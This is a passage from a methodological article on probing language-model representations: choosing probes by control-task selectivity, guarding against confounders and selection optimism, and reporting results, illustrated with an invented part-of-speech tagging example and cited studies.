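Five crowd workers had labelled the opinions in each restaurant review, so their labels can be used to check the edits. In a sample of 529 edits to food or service, the labels confirmed 94% of the edits that both judges accepted and 83% of the whole sample. The judges also rejected half of the correct edits, so the accepted ones may not be typical. Two other language models read accepted negation edits and rated 12% to 22% of them as broken or as changing the opinion or a fact.

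The direction of the results is more certain than their size. Choosing by conflict cases with the extra probes available lowered sensitivity to all four confounders in both models, whichever judge's verdicts Klein used. But the sensitivities of the most accurate Qwen probes ranged from 0.46 to 0.89 with the 86 accepted restaurant edits, and from 0.61 to 1.15 with all 210.

The study covers only linear probes, two models of similar size and one confounder at a time. A probe chosen by Klein's criteria could still depend on another, unlabelled attribute. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply or a replication.

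### What carries over to control tasks

Both kinds of selectivity can vary several-fold among probes that are almost equally accurate, and choosing by either one needs an accuracy requirement.

But Klein's results do not show that choosing by control-task selectivity finds better probes. Klein could use the edits to check the chosen probes separately. With control tasks, selectivity is both the criterion and the result, and there is no comparable test of whether the most selective probe depends more on what the representation encodes. Limiting a probe's capacity does not protect it from confounders either. All of Klein's probes were linear, the kind that Hewitt and Liang found relatively selective, and many were still highly sensitive to the confounder.

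The position controls that Mehrafarin and Konstas used fall between the two approaches. They concern a named confounder, a state's position in the chain of reasoning, but they measure how well a separately trained probe can do by using position, not how much the real probe uses it. Testing the real probe on conflict cases (early states that failed and late states that succeeded) could help show that.

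Part-of-speech tagging also has natural conflict cases, which are words that do not have their usual tag, such as "back" used as a verb. A tagger that ignores context scores 92%, so Hewitt and Liang's development set should contain roughly 3,200 such words. Accuracy on these words would show whether a probe uses context, which random labels cannot show. However, a probe that always chose a word's second most common tag would also score very well without using context.

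Researchers can also run both kinds of control. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tests whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions by checking whether probes can distinguish them from questions that were not in its training data. Braun requires one control with random labels and another with the strongest classifier that can be built from superficial differences between the two sets of questions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly compares its probes with probes trained on shuffled labels and with a classifier based only on which words a text contains. The shuffled-label probes stayed near chance for all five models, but the real probes beat the word-based classifier on most layers for only three.

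## How to choose and report a probe so that its selectivity can be trusted

Klein chose probes on development data and scored them on separate test data, so a lucky choice could not inflate the results. Anyone who chooses a probe by control-task selectivity needs the same separation. They also have to account for the randomness of the control labels and the temptation to adjust the rules after seeing the scores.

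The procedure below has five steps, each illustrated with the same invented example. A researcher has 20,000 tagged words and wants to know how well a small probe can extract parts of speech from one layer of a language model.

### Step 1: Write down the choices

Before training anything, the researcher records these decisions:

- **Probe family and grid.** The probes are MLPs with one hidden layer of 5, 20, 100 or 1,000 units, each with a weight decay of 0 or 0.01. That makes eight settings.
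- **Control task.** Each word type gets one random tag. The control probe shares the real probe's hidden size and weight decay, and both train until their loss stops falling.
- **Selection rule.** Among the settings within half a point of the best development accuracy, the researcher will take the most selective.
- **Final test.** The researcher will use five new control draws, each with new random seeds.

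This step stops the researcher from picking a rule, a grid or a control because of the result it gives. The half-point tolerance also prevents the selection of probes too restricted to do the task well. Half a point is a judgement, but it is reasonable for a development set of 2,000 words. At that size, an accuracy near 96% has a standard error of about 0.44 points, so the rule in effect treats settings within about one standard error of the best as tied. A larger development set would justify a narrower tolerance.

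### Step 2: Split the data by document

The researcher puts 14,000 words in the training set, 2,000 in the development set and 4,000 in the test set, and keeps each document within a single set. Splitting by word or sentence would put parts of the same article in different sets, and a probe could then benefit from the article's topic and vocabulary. For the same reason, the researcher removes duplicate sentences and computes any rescaling of the vectors from the training set alone.

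Control accuracy depends on the share of words that also occurred in training, so it helps to check that this share is similar in the development and test sets.

### Step 3: Choose on development data only

For each setting, the researcher trains one probe on the real task and another on the control task. All settings use the same random control tags, so that none gets an easier set.

| Hidden units | Weight decay | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
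|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 92.8 | 58.9 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 35.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 95.9 | 73.0 | 22.9 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 95.8 | 70.6 | 25.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 96.2 | 84.1 | 12.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 96.0 | 81.9 | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 96.1 | 91.3 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 95.9 | 89.5 | 6.4 |

The best accuracy is 96.2%, so a setting needs at least 95.7% to qualify. This excludes the two five-unit probes. The most selective of the other six has 20 units and a weight decay of 0.01. Choosing by accuracy alone would have led to the probe with 100 units and no weight decay, which is less than half as selective.

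The test set has played no part so far, so it cannot have influenced the choice. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach to choose one of 32 layers. The researchers ran five-fold cross-validation within the training set, keeping matched pairs of texts in the same fold. They took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, which was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, so tiny differences decided the choice. Any luck in that choice could not raise the scores on the evaluation sets, because they were not used to make it.

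### Step 4: Score once on test data

After fixing the setting, the researcher draws five new sets of control labels and trains five new pairs of probes on the original training set. Adding the development words to the training set might improve the probes, but it would make the development and test scores harder to compare.

| Run | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
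|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6 | 72.3 | 23.3 |
| 2 | 95.8 | 71.1 | 24.7 |
| 3 | 95.5 | 73.0 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 24.1 |
| 5 | 95.4 | 72.5 | 22.9 |
| **Average** | **95.6** | **72.1** | **23.5** |

Testing on new text removes the inflation in selectivity that comes from choosing settings on the development words. New control draws and seeds remove the part due to a lucky assignment of tags or a lucky start to training. Researchers must run the test only once, because revising the grid after seeing the result turns the test set into a second development set.

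The five selectivities have a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ gives a standard error of 0.4 points, but this covers only variation from the control draws and seeds. All five runs use the same 4,000 test words, which contribute a standard error of up to 0.8 points that more runs would not reduce. The combined standard error is at most 0.9 points if the words are independent. Words from the same document are not independent, so it is better to resample whole test documents with replacement many times and recompute the five-run average each time.

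### Step 5: Report more than the winner's selectivity

A reader needs four things besides the headline figure:

- **Real and control accuracy separately.** A selectivity of 23.5 could come from 95.6% and 72.1%, or from a useless tagger with 63.5% and 40.0%.
- **The whole grid.** Readers can then apply a different rule. With a tolerance of 0.3 points instead of 0.5, the winner would have been the 20-unit probe without weight decay. Jeon and colleagues released the results for every combination in their EEG study for this kind of reanalysis.
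- **The probe that accuracy alone would have chosen.** Suppose it averages 95.9% on the real test tags and 84.0% on the control tags. The selection rule then cost 0.3 points of accuracy and gained 11.6 points of selectivity.
- **The drop from development to test selectivity.** Here it is 25.2 − 23.5 = 1.7 points.

The drop is only a rough measure of selection optimism, because it also includes ordinary luck in both samples, and it can be negative. A drop of many points suggests that the development set was too small, that information leaked into it or that the test text is of a different kind. In *Probing and Steering*, for example, the AUROC of the probes for high-stakes situations fell by 0.20 to 0.28 between synthetic prompts and real conversations. That is far more than luck in choosing among 32 layers could explain with a training set of 3,000 examples.

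The example's main result fits in one sentence: "MLPs with 20 hidden units tagged 95.6% of test words correctly and predicted 72.1% of random word labels, a selectivity of 23.5 points over five control draws (25.2 on development data)."

### Nested cross-validation for small datasets

With only a few hundred examples, a separate test set is either too small to be informative or leaves too little for training. Nested cross-validation lets every example serve as test data once, without letting it influence the choice of the probe that it tests. For selectivity, both the real and the control probe have to go through both loops:

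1. Divide the documents into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the other four folds' documents into three inner folds. For each setting, train a real and a control probe on two inner folds and score both on the third. Rotate until each inner fold has served once for scoring, then average.
3. Apply the selection rule to these averages to choose a setting.
4. Draw new control labels. Train a real and a control probe with the chosen setting on all the documents from step 2, and score both on the outer fold from step 1. Repeat with several draws.
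5. Go back to step 1 and set aside the next outer fold. After all five, average the real accuracies, the control accuracies and the selectivities.

The main drawback is the extra computation. With eight settings and five draws in step 4, each outer fold requires 48 inner probes and 10 final ones. That makes 290 probes across all the outer folds, compared with 26 for a single split. Linear probes train quickly, so this is a minor burden for them.

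The result is also harder to interpret. The chosen setting may differ between outer folds, so the average describes how well the whole procedure works rather than how selective any one probe is. Hosseini, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *I tried a bunch of things*, a paper on overfitting in brain-data analysis, give the example of different brain regions being selected in different outer folds. A probing study could similarly end up with layer 9 in one fold and layer 20 in another, so it should list the setting chosen in each. Hosseini, Powell and colleagues also warn against rerunning the procedure with a different grid after seeing the result, because this makes the estimate too optimistic again.

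Both loops have to keep related examples in the same fold. Cho and colleagues grouped their outer folds by question, so no question appeared in both training and test data. Their inner folds balanced correct and incorrect answers but did not group them by question. The outer scores are still valid, but the inner loop may have selected settings that work well only on questions seen in training.

### Null runs of the whole pipeline

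A researcher can check the complete procedure by running it repeatedly on data with nothing to find. Every positive result is then false, so the fraction of runs that give one estimates the false-positive rate.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail*, found an error in their analysis this way. They trained linear probes to read attributes such as gender and religion from language models' internal states, and repeated five-fold cross-validation with five random splits of the same sample. An earlier version of the analysis treated the five repetitions as independent and divided the standard error by $\sqrt{5}$. To test this, they replaced the representations with random noise and ran the analysis 400 or 1,000 times in each of 12 configurations. The false positive rate should have been 5%, but it was 22% to 37%.

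A short calculation explains most of this. If all five splits gave the same result, averaging them would not reduce the noise at all. A one-sided 5% test requires a result 1.645 standard errors above chance. With a standard error that is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, the requirement is really

$$\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.74$$

standard errors, which chance exceeds 23% of the time. Cross-validation also made the results 17% to 31% more variable than Hai and Li's formula for independent data assumed, and this raises the expected rate to between 26% and 29%. The measured rates were 22% to 32% in the 11 valid configurations. The 37% came from a configuration that drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680, so the same sentences recurred.

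Without the division by $\sqrt{5}$, the false-positive rate in the valid configurations fell to between 7% and 11%. Hai and Li then multiplied the standard error by 1.4, which lowered the rate to between 2% and 4%. The factor of 1.4 suits their pipeline, and other pipelines need their own null runs.

#### Including the selection step

Hai and Li fixed the layer and penalty, so their null runs involved no selection. The average score on noise was within 0.007 of chance, and only the estimate of uncertainty was wrong. Searching over layers and penalties makes the average score itself too high.

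Hosseini and colleagues demonstrated this with EEG recordings whose labels they had shuffled. In each of about 1,000 simulations, they compared 40 classifier configurations by cross-validation and kept the best. The chosen configurations averaged an AUROC of about 0.516 on the data used to choose them and 0.500 on held-out data. In a second experiment, they adjusted the weights of 64 frequency bands over 400 rounds and ran this search 16 times. All 16 results were significantly above chance on the tuning data, but only one was significantly above chance on the held-out data.

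The brain-imaging study *Five weeks of intermittent transcutaneous vagus nerve stimulation shape neural networks* repeated its feature selection on every set of shuffled labels, which made its results much more conservative. Only three subsets of the data remained significant, and even in those, shuffled labels gave accuracies above 50%.

A suitable null run for selectivity replaces the real tags with a second random assignment of one tag per word type. Both tasks are then equally arbitrary, so the true selectivity is zero at every setting. The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 in full. The winning setting's selectivity will be positive on average on the development set, but should average zero on the test set. Braun notes that positive selectivity on random labels indicates a leak, usually in how the researcher rescaled the data or built the folds.

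This null run tests for leaks and false positives, but it does not show how much optimism to expect in the real search. Larger probes learn random tags better, so the half-point rule would mostly compare the 1,000-unit probes, whereas the real search chose a 20-unit one.

Braun suggests 20 null runs as a quick check of a pipeline. We would expect one false positive if the true false-positive rate were 5% and five if it were 25%. At 25%, there would be only a 2% chance of seeing one or none. Twenty runs would therefore probably reveal an error as large as Hai and Li's, but distinguishing 5% from 8% would take many hundreds.

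Each null run has to retrain the probes. When Braun resampled only the test items and kept the trained probes, the false-positive rate in simulations was 3% to 9%. Retraining on shuffled labels gave 2% to 2.5%. The document resampling in step 4 also keeps the trained probes, so it does not show how much selectivity would change with a different training set.

Braun also found that a quantity subtracted from a probe's score needs its own error estimate. One result had a p-value of 0.0075 when Braun treated an estimated baseline as exact, and 0.0745 when he allowed for the baseline's variability. Selectivity subtracts control accuracy, which is also an estimate, so a test of selectivity has to account for the variation between control draws.

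### Lock boxes, reusable holdouts and preregistration

Hosseini and colleagues use the term *lock box* for data that nobody consults until every decision about the analysis is final. The test set in step 4 is a lock box if the researcher follows this rule. In the example, this means that 4,000 of the 20,000 words can't be used to train or choose a probe. A lock box also works only once. If the result is disappointing and the researcher wants to try again, Hosseini and colleagues say that the new lock box needs new data, not a different division of the old data. With a public corpus such as the Penn Treebank, earlier papers have shown which methods do well on the usual test sentences, so it is hard to keep those sentences from influencing the researcher's decisions.

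*Predicting recovery following stroke* points out that if researchers score several algorithms on the same lock box and then pick the best, its score is inflated again, so ideally they would have a second lock box. The researcher in the worked example avoids this problem by deciding which probe provides the main result before scoring both on the test set.

*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* recommends either a lock box, which is data held back until the final evaluation, or validation on a different dataset. A different dataset protects better against leaks and shows whether a finding generalises. But if selectivity is lower on the second dataset, the cause may be the change of text rather than the way the probe's settings were selected on the first.

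#### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to consult held-out data many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, limits what the researcher learns from each query:

1. The researcher submits a quantity to check, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on the data that the researcher can see and on the holdout.
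3. If the two values are close, the researcher learns only that they agree.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, the researcher gets a value with random noise added.

Most answers reveal very little about the holdout, so the researcher cannot easily tune a probe to its quirks. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the values disagree grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this limit on disagreements as a weakness of the method.

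Thresholdout requires an average of values between 0 and 1, so selectivity has to be rescaled. For each word, let $r$ be 1 if the real probe is right and 0 otherwise, and define $c$ in the same way for the control probe. Then $(1 + r - c)/2$ is always 0, 0.5 or 1, and its average is $(1 + \text{selectivity})/2$. The development set would be the best comparison for the holdout. Large probes score much higher on their training data than on new data, so comparing the holdout with the training set would quickly use up the allowance for disagreements.

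A reusable holdout has considerable drawbacks for a single study. Its guarantee assumes independent examples, but words in running text are not independent. The threshold also hides small differences. With a threshold of two points, the researcher in the example would probably never see the drop of 1.7. Hosseini and colleagues add that the method only limits the error, and that measuring it would take a second lock box. A reusable holdout makes more sense for a shared benchmark that many teams use over several years.

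#### Preregistration

To preregister a study, researchers deposit a time-stamped analysis plan before they begin. In the strict version that Hosseini and colleagues describe, the plan fixes every setting. Researchers can then use all the data for the final estimate, but they cannot tune anything, so a poor guess about the hidden size or layer may produce a poor probe.

Probe researchers can avoid most of this drawback by preregistering the grid and the selection rule from step 1 instead of a single setting. They still need separate data for choosing the setting and testing the probe. They also have to decide on the rule before seeing how the probes behave, and report any later change. For instance, if the best setting is at the edge of the grid, they can extend the grid but should say so.

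A preregistered plan and a lock box work well together. *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment* randomly set aside videos of 186 infants before model training began. The researchers opened this set only after registering their features, preprocessing and algorithms. The AUROC on it was 0.77, close to the cross-validation result. However, only 19 of the infants belonged to the smaller class, so a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.90, which is narrow enough to reveal a large overstatement in the cross-validation result but too wide to reveal a modest one.

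Another option is *blind analysis*, in which researchers tune their methods without seeing the result of interest. Someone studying parts of speech could choose the layer and hidden size using another property, such as dependency edges, and then use the same settings for tagging. This saves the tagging data for the final test, but the best settings for one property may work poorly for another.

### Would a fixed linear probe be simpler?

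A researcher could instead train a linear probe with standard settings and tune nothing. Hewitt and Liang found linear probes relatively selective without a search. Linear probes also take little compute to train and are easy to compare across studies. If the researcher fixes every setting in advance, the grid has only one entry, step 3 is unnecessary and there is no selection optimism. The development data can then go into the test set.

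But choosing a linear probe leaves many other decisions open. The simplest probe in *Probing and Steering* takes the difference between the average vectors of two classes. It has no penalty and no training steps, yet the researchers still had to choose one of 32 layers and decide which tokens' vectors to use. For high-stakes situations, averaging over all the tokens gave an AUROC of 0.737 on new data, compared with about 0.69 for the last token alone. For sycophancy, the last token worked better.

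Choosing the layer with only one of the probes can also bias a comparison between them. The researchers chose it with the difference-of-means probe and then used the same layer for logistic regression. They acknowledge that this mildly favours difference-of-means.

Choosing a layer without comparing it to others can also lower a probe's score. Hai and Li used the middle layer in their main experiments, but they also scanned every layer of two smaller models. The best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight cases, and it beat the last layer by 0.9 to 6.0 AUROC points.

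Logistic regression also needs a penalty in practice when the vectors have thousands of dimensions, and Jiang's experiments showed that the wrong one can badly hurt a linear probe. *Probing and Steering* copied its penalty from an earlier study, which is a sensible way to avoid tuning. However, if the earlier researchers had chosen a setting on the same dataset, anyone who reused it there would inherit their selection optimism.

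A fixed probe still needs a control task. Even with a single linear probe, a researcher who tries both random tags and shuffled tags as controls and reports the more favourable result is selecting. Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 therefore apply to fixed probes too.

### Errors that held-out scoring cannot repair

Testing on fresh data removes luck from a score, but a flaw in the method will affect the test score just as it affected the development score.

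Similar selectivity on the development and test sets does not show that the control was well chosen. If none of the words in either set occurred in training, a control probe stays near chance however large it is. An over-parameterised probe could then have a selectivity of 80 points on both sets, and this agreement would not show whether it can memorise words. Random tags also cannot reveal that a probe depends on a confounder, as Klein's linear probes did.

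A selection rule that favours overly restricted probes causes similar problems. Without the accuracy requirement, the researcher in the example would have chosen five hidden units with weight decay, which had a selectivity of 35.5. Its test selectivity would probably also be about 35, because the probe really is bad at memorising, but it makes nearly twice as many errors on the real tags as the 20-unit probe.

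The control probe may also fit badly because of how it was trained. Suppose the researcher stops training after a few steps, which is enough for the real tags but leaves control accuracy at 50%. The 20-unit probe would then have a selectivity of about 45 points in every control draw and on new test data. Low control accuracy alone does not show that the probe was undertrained, because a small probe should be bad at learning random tags. To check, the researcher has to train the control probe for longer and try other learning rates. If its accuracy rises substantially, the original selectivity was too high.
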